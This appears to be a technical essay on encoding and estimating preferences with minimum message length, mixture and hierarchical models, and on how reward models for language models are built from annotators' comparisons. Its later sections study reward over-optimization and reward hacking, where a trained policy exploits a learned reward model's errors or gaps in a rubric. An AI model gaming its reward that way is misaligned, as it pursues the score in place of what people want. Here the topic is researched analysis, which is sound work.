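| Two types | 91 | 9 | 722 | 822 |

A single utility function takes few bits to state, but its gap of 0.49 noise levels matches nobody's preferences, because the real gaps are 1.39 and −1.39. Separate utility functions encode the choices in the fewest bits, partly by fitting noise, but stating their parameters uses up the bits saved. Two types give the shortest message here, but the ranking depends on the population. If each person's probability of choosing coffee were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, separate utility functions would give the shortest average message of any code, because the uniform prior would then be correct.

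### Parameters that multiply with people

Fitting a separate utility function to each person can also bias the estimate of a parameter that everyone shares. Suppose each person chooses between coffee and tea once in the evening and once in the morning. The evening difference in utility between the two drinks varies from person to person, and the morning difference is larger by the same amount β for everyone. Each additional person provides evidence about β but also adds an individual parameter, which statisticians call incidental. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed in 1948 that maximum likelihood estimates can stay biased in such problems no matter how many people are added.

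Arellano (2003) works through the logit case in *Discrete Choices with Panel Data*. Someone who takes the same drink both times does not affect the estimate of β, because an infinite gap in favour of that drink fits both choices perfectly. For someone who switches, the best-fitting gap is −β/2 in the evening and β/2 in the morning. If F is the logit rule, each of the two choices has probability F(β/2) when the morning drink was coffee, and 1 − F(β/2) when it was tea. Maximum likelihood therefore sets F(β/2) equal to the share of switchers who took coffee in the morning. But the real share is F(β), because a switcher's own taste cancels out of the odds of coffee then tea against tea then coffee. The estimate of β therefore tends to twice the true value. If β is 1, 73% of switchers take coffee in the morning, and maximum likelihood gives an estimate of 2.

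More choices per person reduce the bias. Greene (2004), in *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models*, simulated 1,000 people whose choices depended on two features, each with a true weight of 1. These are the average logit estimates of the first weight over 200 simulations:

| Choices per person | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
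| Estimated weight | 2.02 | 1.70 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.07 |

Increasing the number of people from 100 to 1,000 did not remove the bias. *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (2017) gives the rule of thumb that the bias is of the order of the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. With one parameter per person, this ratio depends only on how many choices each person makes, so adding people does not change it.

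*An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters* (2026) simulates a model with two kinds of error and a separate parameter for each of 500 units. Maximum likelihood could drive one kind of error to the lowest value the search allowed, which removed it from the fitted model rather than just misestimating it. An analyst trying to separate noise from bias could likewise end up with a model that omits one of them.

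Under the logit rule, the analyst can remove the bias exactly by using only the probability of each person's record given how many coffees it contains, which doesn't depend on that person's taste. With two choices each, the estimate of β then comes from F(β) instead of F(β/2). The method gives no utility function for any individual, and it relies on the logit rule. Arellano describes a proof by Gary Chamberlain that, with two choices per person and features of limited range, other noise distributions leave some values of the shared parameters undetermined unless the analyst restricts how tastes vary. The exact shape of the noise can therefore matter a great deal here, though it barely matters for one person choosing between two drinks.

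### The MML solution and its limits

In Neyman and Scott's original problem, an analyst measures each of N objects twice. The objects have different true values, but every measurement has the same error variance σ². Maximum likelihood places each object's value midway between its two measurements. It therefore underestimates the errors, and its estimate of σ² tends to σ²/2 as N grows. Dowe and Wallace (1997), in *Resolving the Neyman-Scott problem by Minimum Message Length*, use the Wallace-Freeman formula to correct this.

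Let S be the sum over objects of half the squared difference between the two measurements. In nats, and leaving out constants, the best-fitting object values encode the data in

2N log σ + S/(2σ²)

This is smallest at σ² = S/(2N), and S is close to N times the true variance. The full message must also state N object values. The best cell for each is √6 σ wide, so a smaller σ requires more precise values, and stating them all adds −N log σ. The total is then

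N log σ + S/(2σ²)

which is smallest at σ² = S/N, the correct answer. Maximum likelihood gets the precision of N parameters for nothing, while MML has to pay for it.

This correction depends on the prior for the object values. The calculation above uses one that doesn't depend on σ. *MML is not consistent for Neyman-Scott* (Brand, 2016) considers a scale-free prior, which in effect measures the spread of the objects in units of σ. Each cell's prior probability is then the same for every σ, so the extra term disappears and the estimate tends to σ²/2 again. Brand also objects that supporters of MML have argued for its consistency only informally, and demonstrated it with approximations instead of strict MML.

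*Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* reports that the best predictive estimate tends to 3σ²/2, so an analyst who only wants to predict should use it instead of either earlier value. This limit is the variance of the difference between a new measurement of an object and the average of its first two. The new measurement's error contributes σ², and the error in the average contributes σ²/2.

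The argument only partly carries over to choices. After one or two choices, the best cell for a coffee probability of 0.5 is wider than the whole range of probabilities, so the Wallace-Freeman formula isn't reliable, though it still helps with a good prior. Suppose β is 1 and the coffee probabilities at the midpoint between each person's morning and evening gaps are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the prior matches this spread, the formula's estimate of β tends to about 1.1 instead of 2, but a different prior gives a different limit.

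This partial success fits a more general result in *Minimum message length analysis of multiple short time series*, which shows that an approximate version of the conditional method is a Wallace-Freeman estimate with a particular prior, if the analyst first rewrites the individual parameters so that they carry no information about the shared one. Arellano explains that corrections of this kind can reduce the bias from the order of 1/T to 1/T², where T is the number of choices per person. Such corrections therefore help much more with ten choices per person than with two.

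### Hierarchical models

Separate utility functions take so many bits because the uniform prior for each person ignores everyone else's choices. A hierarchical model assumes that individual tastes come from a shared distribution, and infers that distribution from everyone's choices. Utility functions near the group's average then have short codewords.

Suppose the group's utility gaps follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and a person's own choices give an estimate with standard error s, at a distance d from the group's mean. Compared with that person's best fit, the message needs about

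½ log₂(1 + τ²/s²) + 0.72 d²/(τ² + s²)

more bits. If the average person takes coffee seven times in ten, the group's mean gap is 0.85, and ten choices give a standard error of 0.69. With a vague prior whose standard deviation is 3, the parameter of an average person adds 2.2 bits. If the group's tastes have a standard deviation of only 0.3, it adds 0.12 bits. Over 100 people close to the average, the group prior saves about 200 bits, far more than it takes to state its mean and spread.

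The group prior does worse than the vague one for people far from the average. Someone who takes coffee three times in ten has an estimated gap of −0.85. Encoding this person takes 3.8 extra bits with the group prior and 2.4 with the vague one. The group prior also moves the estimate from −0.85 to 0.58, most of the way to the mean. The model then gives this person a 64% probability of choosing coffee, although most of their choices were tea.

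A hierarchical model removes the incidental-parameter bias if the analyst averages over the individual tastes instead of fitting them, and assumes the right distribution for them. A standard hierarchical model assumes that a person's baseline taste is uncorrelated with the features of the options that person faces. This was false in Greene's simulations, as it would be if coffee lovers tended to live near expensive cafés. The true value of both weights was 1, but with three choices per person and probit noise, the hierarchical model estimated them as 0.42 and 2.63. Fitting a separate baseline for each person gave 1.87 and 1.77, and ignoring individual differences gave 0.95 and 0.66, the closest of the three to the true values.

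### Reward functions from several demonstrators

In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) apply the hierarchical idea to sequences of actions. Each demonstration has its own reward function, and the analyst infers both these functions and their distribution. In their first model, the rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, and the demonstrator follows the logit rule with an unknown noise level.

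The hierarchical model was tested in randomly generated environments, with simulated demonstrators who had different goals and acted for 50 steps each. A comparison model assumed that everyone had the same reward function. As the number of demonstrations grew, the hierarchical model improved and the comparison model slowly got worse, because a single reward function could not represent demonstrators with different goals.

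Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf consider the logit rule awkward and hard to justify, so they also offer a model without it. The analyst first infers each demonstrator's policy, then gives weight to the reward functions under which that policy would be nearly optimal. A prior specifies how far from optimal the demonstrators are likely to be. The model still makes an assumption about how people plan, but assuming that they usually lose little reward may be easier to defend than a precise formula for their mistakes.

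A neural network can learn a prior over reward functions without anyone writing it down. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train on many related tasks to find a good starting point for the network's parameters. For a new task, a few small adjustments from this starting point should be enough to make unseen demonstrations probable:

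parameters for the task = θ − α × gradient of the misfit at θ

Here θ is the starting point, α is the size of the adjustment, and the misfit is measured on a few demonstrations of the new task. Reward functions closer to θ are easier to reach, much as a hierarchical prior gives shorter codewords to people nearer the average. The method assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so a person with unusual goals is at the same disadvantage as the tea drinker above.

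### How many types

Sorting people into types reintroduces incidental parameters, because each person's type must also be inferred. Suppose the 100 colleagues make only three choices each. The shortest message that assigns everyone to one of two types puts those who chose tea all three times in one type and everyone else in the other. The fitted coffee probabilities are 0 and 0.74, and adding more people doesn't bring them closer to the true values of 0.2 and 0.8.

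A finite mixture model, which economists also call a latent class model, avoids this by leaving the memberships open. It gives each person's record the probability

P(choices) = Σ_k w_k P(choices | type k)

where w_k is the share of type k in the population. Before the parameters, the mixture encodes the three choices of all 100 people in 268 bits, compared with 273 when the message assigns everyone to a type. With enough people it also recovers the real types. Two choices each would not be enough, because the frequencies of zero, one and two coffees provide only two independent numbers, while the model has two coffee probabilities and a share to estimate.

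The analyst can choose the number of types by comparing the length of the complete message for one type, two types, and so on. Snob, a program that goes back to 1968 work by Wallace and David Boulton, searches by merging two types or splitting one whenever this shortens the message. Baxter and Oliver note in *Finding Overlapping Distributions with MML* (1997) that an analyst needs more data to separate groups that overlap heavily.

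BIC is a popular approximation to the marginal likelihood, but its usual derivation fails here. The derivation assumes that the likelihood has a single peak at the best parameter values and falls away from it in every direction. Suppose everyone belongs to one type and the analyst fits two. The model can give the second type a share of zero, so that its coffee probability has no effect, or make the two types identical, so that their shares have no effect. Either way, a ridge of parameter values fits equally well, and the Fisher information matrix is singular. BIC still adds ½ log₂ n bits for each parameter, although the data don't determine every parameter precisely enough to need that many, so it overstates the code length of the larger model. The analyst can instead calculate the marginal likelihood itself, or cross-validate by holding out all of a person's choices together.

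Classification-based criteria add a penalty for uncertainty about which type each person belongs to. The integrated completed likelihood, for example, starts from BIC and adds the entropy of each person's membership, −Σ q_k log₂ q_k, where q_k is the probability that the person belongs to type k. It can therefore select fewer types than BIC does. Suppose 1,000 people choose ten times each, and half take coffee with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.4. Using two types instead of one saves about 44 bits, and BIC adds 10 to 13 bits for the two extra parameters, so it selects two types. But the average person's membership has an entropy of 0.75 bits, which adds about 750 bits in total, so the classification criterion selects one. BIC is therefore more suitable for finding out whether people differ, while the classification criterion is meant for sorting them into types.

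### Two types of gambler

*Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper, 2010) is the best-known application of finite mixture models to risky choice. It fitted such a model to three experiments, two Swiss and one Chinese, in which people faced many gambles with real gains and losses. The same two main types appeared in all three. About 80% of the participants distorted probabilities as prospect theory describes. The rest took probabilities almost at face value and behaved essentially as if maximizing expected winnings.

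Bruhin and colleagues report that nearly every person had a probability close to 1 of belonging to one particular type. A membership probability of 0.99 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so a classification penalty would hardly count against their model. The agreement across three data sets is good evidence that a minority of people weight probabilities differently from the rest.

Clean assignment of people to types is weaker evidence on its own that the types are separate, because a continuous spread of preferences can also produce it when each person makes many choices. Suppose coffee probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and everyone makes 100 choices. A model with types at 0.25 and 0.75 would assign 97% of people to one type with a probability above 0.98, even though the population has no natural division. The data would also support more and more types as the number of people grew.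 The best number of types therefore depends partly on the sample size, and an analyst shouldn't read it as a count of the kinds of people there are.

### Reward models for groups of annotators

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a reward model on comparisons by many annotators. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard approach, in which a single reward function is fitted to the average of the annotators' choice probabilities, although each annotator has their own utilities. The first row of the table for the 100 colleagues is an example of this approach. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and connects the problem to hierarchical models.

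Several recent systems learn more than one reward function, and they limit the number in different ways:

- *MiCRo* (2025) uses a mixture of K logit models whose shares depend on the prompt. K is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer chooses instead of learning it with the rewards.
- *PrefMoE* (2026) trains a reward model for sequences of actions with several expert subnetworks, and routes each sequence among them. In a network of this kind, the designer fixes the number of experts as part of the architecture.
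- Low-rank reward modelling, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes, learns K basic reward functions and represents each annotator as a weighted combination of them. A new annotator needs only K weights, which very few comparisons can provide.
- *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a population of types but doesn't fit a separate reward function to each. It trains one model to infer a new person's rewards directly from a few of that person's comparisons.

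With four types, identifying an annotator's type takes at most about 2 bits. Describing each annotator as a weighted combination of four basic reward functions takes more bits, because the message must include four weights, but it allows mixtures of tastes that no fixed list of types can represent.

It also matters whether a model assigns hidden groups to annotators or, as *MiCRo* does, to individual comparisons. If half the annotators always prefer response A to response B and the other half always prefer B, the answers to that one comparison look the same as if everyone were indifferent. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the people who agree on this comparison also agree on others. A data set that doesn't record who gave each answer therefore lacks the most direct evidence for groups, and a model fitted to it has to rely on assumptions about how preferences vary between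 prompts.

Choices reveal only the ratio of the utility gap to the noise level, so a group that seems to have weak preferences may instead consist of careless annotators. *PrefMoE* notes that even one annotator may judge inconsistently over time, and that some preference labels now come from language models. A fitted group may therefore reflect distinct values, fatigue, or the habits of a particular language model.

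### Minorities that do not yet repay their bits

A penalty on extra types affects small groups most, because they supply little of the evidence. Suppose most people take coffee with probability 0.8 and a minority takes it with probability 0.2. The table shows how many people the analyst needs before a second type shortens the expected message. It uses BIC's penalty for the two extra parameters as a rough guide, with the number of people as the sample size.

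| Minority's share | Choices per person | Saving per person, in bits | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.060 | about 110 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.0016 | about 8,400 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.047 | about 155 |

When each person makes three choices, a 1% minority needs about 84 members in the data before the model includes it. Until then, the model treats their choices as mistakes by people who prefer coffee. It also underestimates the strength of the majority's preference. With a 10% minority, the model fits a single gap of 1.05 noise levels, although the majority's real gap is 1.39.

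Adding choices per person helps the minority far more than adding people. Going from three choices per person to ten reduces the number of people needed by a factor of more than 50, because a person who chooses tea three times out of three may be doing so by chance, but eight times out of ten is probably not chance. An analyst who worries about small groups should therefore ask fewer people more questions, as long as the sample still includes the minority.

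Knowing in advance who belongs to the group also helps. For a 10% minority with three choices each, known membership raises the saving from 0.06 bits per person to 0.31, and the second type then needs one extra parameter instead of two. But this works only for groups that someone has thought to record, such as people who share a language or a disability, and not for a minority that has only its preferences in common.

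As with the almond milk allergy, an assistant can keep the second type at whatever probability the data support, and ask new users a question or two before assuming they belong to the majority. It can't do this if the developer merges the answers first. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes how developers often combine annotators' answers by majority vote or by merging their rankings. Among the 100 colleagues, a majority vote would almost always record coffee. The preferences of the thirty who prefer tea would be missing from the training data, and no choice of penalty could recover them.

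## Complexity in neural reward models

Developers usually turn annotators' comparisons into a reward function by training a neural network with billions of weights. If each weight counted as a parameter, the network would be rejected under BIC and similar penalties however well it predicted new comparisons. Measuring how much detail the network has learned from the comparisons therefore requires something other than a parameter count.

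### The bit budget of a preference data set

Training starts from a pretrained language model, which has already learned from a large body of text. The developer adds a reward head. This small final layer, as *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) describes, turns the network's internal summary of a prompt and a response into a single score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the code length of the labels under the logit rule:

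loss = −Σ log₂ [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))]

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, y⁺ is the response the annotator chose, and y⁻ is the one they rejected. The texts add nothing to this length, because the sender and receiver both have them.

Without a model, encoding 100,000 binary labels takes 100,000 bits. Suppose the reward model predicts every label with 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time. Each label then takes 0.811 bits on average, which saves about 18,900 bits in total. At this sample size BIC adds 8.3 bits per parameter, so the saving offsets the penalty for about 2,270 parameters. A network with 8 billion weights often has about 4,000 in its reward head, so the penalty for the head alone would exceed the saving. The penalty for all 8 billion would be about 66 billion bits.

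The actual gain is also uneven across comparisons. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tracked reward models during training and found that they predicted close to even odds on most comparisons. Their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed response length.

Counting weights fails as a measure of complexity partly because the labels don't determine each weight separately. Many different settings give the same predictions, as with the redundant noise level in the coffee drinker's model. The count also includes what the network learned in pretraining. The receiver can already have a copy of the pretrained model, so the message needs to describe only how training on the labels changed it.

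### Sending labels instead of weights

Prequential coding does not require sending the weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for a pretrained model. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of the model and train them in the same way on each label, so the receiver ends up with the trained network after receiving only the labels.

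Retraining a large network from scratch after every label would take too long, so analysts usually encode labels in blocks. This table uses invented but plausible figures:

| Labels | Model that encodes them | Bits per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | Fair coin | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | Trained on the first 1,000 | 0.93 | 8,370 |
| 10,001 to 30,000 | Trained on the first 10,000 | 0.86 | 17,200 |
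| 30,001 to 100,000 | Trained on the first 30,000 | 0.82 | 57,400 |
| All | | 0.84 | 83,970 |

The final model, trained on all the labels, would encode 100,000 new ones in about 81,130 bits. Donoway and colleagues call the difference the excess description length:

excess description length = prequential length − n × (average bits per new label)

Here it is about 2,840 bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a similar quantity as the area between the learning curve and the level at which it flattens out. A network with billions of weights can therefore absorb only a few thousand bits from the labels, and the whole message is still 16,000 bits shorter than one coded with a fair-coin model.

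A related measure, the regret in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), subtracts the length of the training labels under the final model, whereas excess description length subtracts the length of new labels. The two measures differ sharply if the model overfits. Suppose the developer keeps training the final model until it encodes the old labels in 0.30 bits each, while new labels take 0.95 bits each. The regret is then about 54,000 bits, and the excess description length is −11,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues explain that a negative average excess description length means training has made predictions worse, which can happen when training continues far past the best stopping point.

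Their toy models also show that random labels produce an excess description length near zero, so careless labelling isn't mistaken for complexity. But a rule that applies only to rare inputs adds very little to this length, however important it is, just as the almond allergy barely shortened the coffee drinker's message.

The result also depends on the pretrained model. If that model already predicts an annotator's taste, the labels take few bits to encode. Labels from an equally consistent annotator with unusual tastes take more, so the measure reflects how poorly the network predicted the labels rather than how complicated the person's preferences are.

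*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) encoded the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits in 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed length. Preference labels could never be compressed that far, because annotators disagree with each other and with themselves. Nobody appears to have published a prequential description length for a reward model, although calculating one requires only the loss on each batch before the model trains on it and the final model's loss on new comparisons.

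### Codes for the change in the weights

A variational code does describe the weights, but only as precisely as the labels justify. The analyst chooses a prior over the weights, centred on their pretrained values, and training produces a distribution q instead of a single setting. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) gives the total length as

length = average over q of [−log₂ P(labels | weights)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

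The KL divergence measures how far q has moved from the prior, in bits. If both distributions are bell curves, a weight that moves by μ from its pretrained value adds

log₂(τ/s) + 0.72 (s² + μ²)/τ² − 0.72

bits, where τ is the prior's standard deviation and s is the standard deviation under q. A weight that the labels leave undetermined keeps its prior distribution and adds nothing. One with a typical shift, which the labels pin down to a tenth of the prior's width, adds about 3.3 bits. The budget of 18,900 bits would pay for some 5,700 such weights, and the other billions would be free.

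For a preference data set, the variational code would give separate lengths for the labels and for the change in the weights. The length for the weights could be a large overestimate, because it depends on how well the chosen family of distributions fits. On the handwritten digits, the variational code was six times as long as the prequential code.

Low-rank adaptation restricts the change itself by freezing the pretrained weights and adding the product of two narrow matrices to selected weight matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, while a change of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers. These would still take 29 times the whole budget at BIC's 8.3 bits each. A short code for a low-rank change must therefore also record most of its numbers at very low precision. Donoway and colleagues suggest dividing the excess description length by the number of trainable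 weights. In the example above, that gives 0.04 bits per weight for this one matrix.

### A replacement for the parameter count

Singular learning theory handles models whose Fisher information matrix is singular, as it is when different weights give the same predictions. It asks what share of the prior's volume lies close to the best fit. If V(ε) is the share of settings whose average loss is within ε of the best, then for small ε, leaving out logarithmic factors,

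V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Specifying a region with share V(ε) takes −log₂ V(ε) bits. With n observations the useful precision is about ε = 1/n, so the penalty is roughly λ log₂ n bits. In an ordinary model with k parameters, λ is k/2 and the penalty matches BIC's. The redundant noise level in the coffee drinker's model 1 raises k from 1 to 2 but leaves λ at ½.

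With 100,000 comparisons, a reward model could beat the fair coin only if λ were below about 1,140. Even a network with billions of weights might meet that condition if most directions in weight space hardly affect its scores.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that there is a two-part code whose excess length depends on the local learning coefficient, a version of λ for the region around a trained network. It also reports experiments on Pythia, a family of language models, compressed by rounding the weights, factorizing the weight matrices and other methods. Models with lower estimated coefficients could generally be compressed further, and in some cases the relationship was nearly linear. A reward model would need its own estimate, based on preference labels. The formula also holds only for large samples, and 100,000 labels may be too few for a network of this size.

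### What the usual controls restrict

Developers rarely calculate any of these code lengths. They use controls that limit overfitting in other ways:

| Control | What the developer does | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Stops when the loss on held-out comparisons stops falling | How far training moves the weights |
| Weight penalty | Adds a multiple of the squared weights, or of their squared changes, to the loss | The size of the weights or changes |
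| Information bottleneck | Adds noise to the internal summary and penalizes the information it carries | How much about each response can affect its score |
| Ensemble | Trains several reward models and lowers the score where they disagree | Reward for responses that the models score differently |
| Divergence budget | Limits how far the language model moves from its starting point | How hard it can exploit the reward model's errors |

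A penalty on squared weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. For a pretrained network, this penalizes what the network learned in pretraining as well as what it learned from the preference labels. Penalizing the squared change in each weight from its pretrained value is closer to the variational code.

An information bottleneck also uses a KL penalty, but it limits the bits that pass through the network for each response, not the bits needed to describe the network. A tight bottleneck keeps the information that predicts labels using the fewest bits. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, the bottleneck may keep response length.

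An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one, so a penalty on parameter count would be much larger for the ensemble. But if the sender gives each network equal weight and averages the probabilities they assign to the whole record, the code length is at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits longer than the best network's. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents ensembles as a practical way to estimate uncertainty. However, an ensemble can reveal only errors on which its members differ, so it won't reveal a bias toward length that they all learned from the same labels.

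### Optimizing against a learned reward

A reward model's errors matter more once a developer trains a language model to score well on it. In a small navigation task in *Argumentative Reward Learning* (2022), a reward model overfitted to 100 human preferences. It gave high reward for moving down near the start, and the agent trained on it simply moved down.

Choosing the response with the highest score also favors responses that the reward model overestimates. Suppose that a response's score is the sum of its true reward and the model's error, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses has an average score of 4.6 but an average true reward of only 2.3. As the number of responses grows, the average true reward keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. If the largest overestimates occur on bad responses, the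 true reward can instead fall, which is called over-optimization.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022 by training smaller proxy models on labels from a fixed "gold" reward model, which they used in place of human annotators. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward rose roughly as √K, where K is the KL divergence between the optimized language model and its starting point, and then levelled off or fell. Gao and colleagues didn't find an equally clear rule for the number of comparisons.

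Aouad and colleagues derive one. Let σ be the standard deviation of the gold reward, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. With K in nats, the gain in average gold reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K applies because a policy close to its starting point can't concentrate on the rarest good responses. The limit from M applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, in this model, carry no information about any others. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the second limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The bound implies that K should grow with the logarithm of M, since a larger K risks over-optimization and a smaller one wastes information.

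They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The largest data set had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, selected the response that the proxy scored highest among N candidates, and recorded the gold reward at the best N. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation across data sets, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The two logarithmic forms were barely distinguishable at that size, but the advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies.

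Adding logit noise changed 33.6% of the labels. The √(log M) curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation, though log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human labels and trained policies to future work. Their peak values also rely on using the gold reward to pick the best N, which a developer with only human labels can't do.

Larger reward models have often done better under optimization, the opposite of what their parameter counts would suggest. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier studies in which larger proxy models reached higher gold scores, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one under methods that train directly on preferences. Repeated retraining on new feedback also slows over-optimization, with smaller gains each time, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era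 of Large Models* (2026).

Complexity penalties and held-out tests don't reliably catch the errors that optimization exposes. Suppose one response in 8,192 has a flaw that gives it an extremely high score. A test of 1,000 comparisons has only about a one in five chance of including such a response, but a system that picks the highest-scoring of 8,192 candidates will have at least one among them on 63% of prompts.

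### Compressing preferences into principles

A short list of written principles is easier to inspect than a neural network. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) treats finding such a list as a compression problem. The method looks for at most n principles that let a language model reproduce as many of the original preference labels as possible.

The ICAI algorithm prompts a language model to propose principles, such as preferring the more polite response, that explain individual comparisons. It groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each principle to the comparisons, and the algorithm keeps the principles whose correct labels most outnumber their incorrect ones. It drops any principle that applies to less than 10% of the data, which would also exclude a rare but important safety rule.

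Findeis and colleagues derived principles from 65 of the 648 human-labelled comparisons in AlpacaEval and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o matched the original labels about as well with the principles as without them. They then reversed every label to test whether principles could override the model's own judgement. GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels rose from 27% without principles to 66% with them.

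Agreement of 66% saves less than 5 bits on 65 labels, which isn't enough to encode even one short sentence. On 100,000 labels, it would save about 7,500 bits, enough to encode several hundred words. A one-bit instruction for GPT-4o to reverse its usual judgement would have done better on the reversed labels, with 73% agreement. ICAI doesn't look for such a message because it limits the number of principles, not their code length. A reader would in any case learn little about the annotators from it.

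Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, examined what such a list leaves out. They used three data sets and six language-model setups, and compared ICAI with ICAI+, which discards weak principles early and rewrites marginal ones. A list of principles doesn't specify what to do when they conflict, so they tried several rules:

| Rule for combining principles | ICAI, training labels | ICAI, new labels | ICAI+, new labels |
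|---|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 66.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies | 65.2% | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Majority voting with ICAI was almost nine percentage points less accurate on new labels than on the training labels. The search had chosen up to 30 principles to maximize majority-vote accuracy on those training labels, with no complexity penalty. Specifying a choice of 30 principles out of 100 would take 85 bits.

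With the same ICAI principles, the language model and the majority vote agreed on only 73% of comparisons, and ICAI+ raised this to 78%. When two different language models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed about which response it favoured roughly 73% of the time, while repeated runs of one model agreed 81% of the time. The rule that reproduces the labels therefore depends partly on the model that applies the principles.

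A rule's complexity also depends on the language used to state it. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to represent a majority vote among an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles that is at least 16,384 leaves, although the same rule can be stated briefly in English as "take the majority". A penalty on tree size therefore favours rules in which one principle overrides the others, whether or not annotators judge that way.

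### How much comes from the labels

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, derived a rubric, a structured list of criteria, from only 70 comparisons. A language model proposes criteria for each comparison and revises them until they produce the recorded label. The method then selects a varied subset by maximizing

½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

The columns of E are numerical representations of the criteria's meanings, |R| is the number of criteria, and ε is a tolerance. The coding rate is higher when the criteria differ more in meaning. It doesn't use labels, so it measures redundancy rather than the trade-off between fit and length.

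On RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% with the rubric and 74.4% without it. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly compressible. But 70 labels contain at most 70 bits, far fewer than it takes to write out a rubric, so most of the rubric's content and most of the accuracy must have come from the language models. A prompt that experts wrote for another benchmark scored 78.9% with Qwen3-8B as the judge. With the larger Qwen3-32B, that prompt scored 83.2% and the learned rubric scored 82.3%.

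Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, come closer to counting the bits that the labels supply. They train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the numerical representations of paired responses. The autoencoder learns 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical comparison. A language model then names the features, and a logistic regression estimates each feature's effect on the labels.

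The autoencoder is trained without the labels, so a receiver with the same texts and software could rebuild it. Only 33 numbers need to be fitted to the labels, which takes about 270 bits for 100,000 comparisons at BIC's rate. Across seven data sets, the features had an average AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. (AUC is the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. This result applies better to matters of taste than to matters of fact, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. They did so partly because their text representations were unlikely to capture correctness.

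Written criteria can also serve directly as a reward, usually as a weighted sum of scores, but they can still be over-optimized. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a system can exploit gaps in a rubric, so a higher score may not mean a better response.

### Labels and wants

A principle can shorten the encoding of preference labels and still misstate what annotators want. Findeis and colleagues tested "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" as a reason to choose a response. In PRISM, a set of conversations with annotators from many countries, the principle applied to 97% of 7,490 comparisons and matched the annotator's choice in 57.7% of them. Using it to encode the labels saves about 125 bits, while naming it from a list of 400 candidates and stating its accuracy takes about 15. In AlpacaEval it saves less than one bit.

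The PRISM result justifies including the principle in a model of the labels, but few people would say they want answers that are too long. Annotators may value detail, or may take length as a sign of effort when they lack time to check the content. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their principles correlate with the labels but don't reveal the annotators' reasons, and that several constitutions may explain the same labels equally well.

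People's stated values may not settle the question either. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), adding people's stated priorities to a model of which responses they rewarded changed its score from 65.59 to 65.53, well within the margin of error. Either the stated priorities were too abstract to predict particular choices, or the choices didn't follow them.

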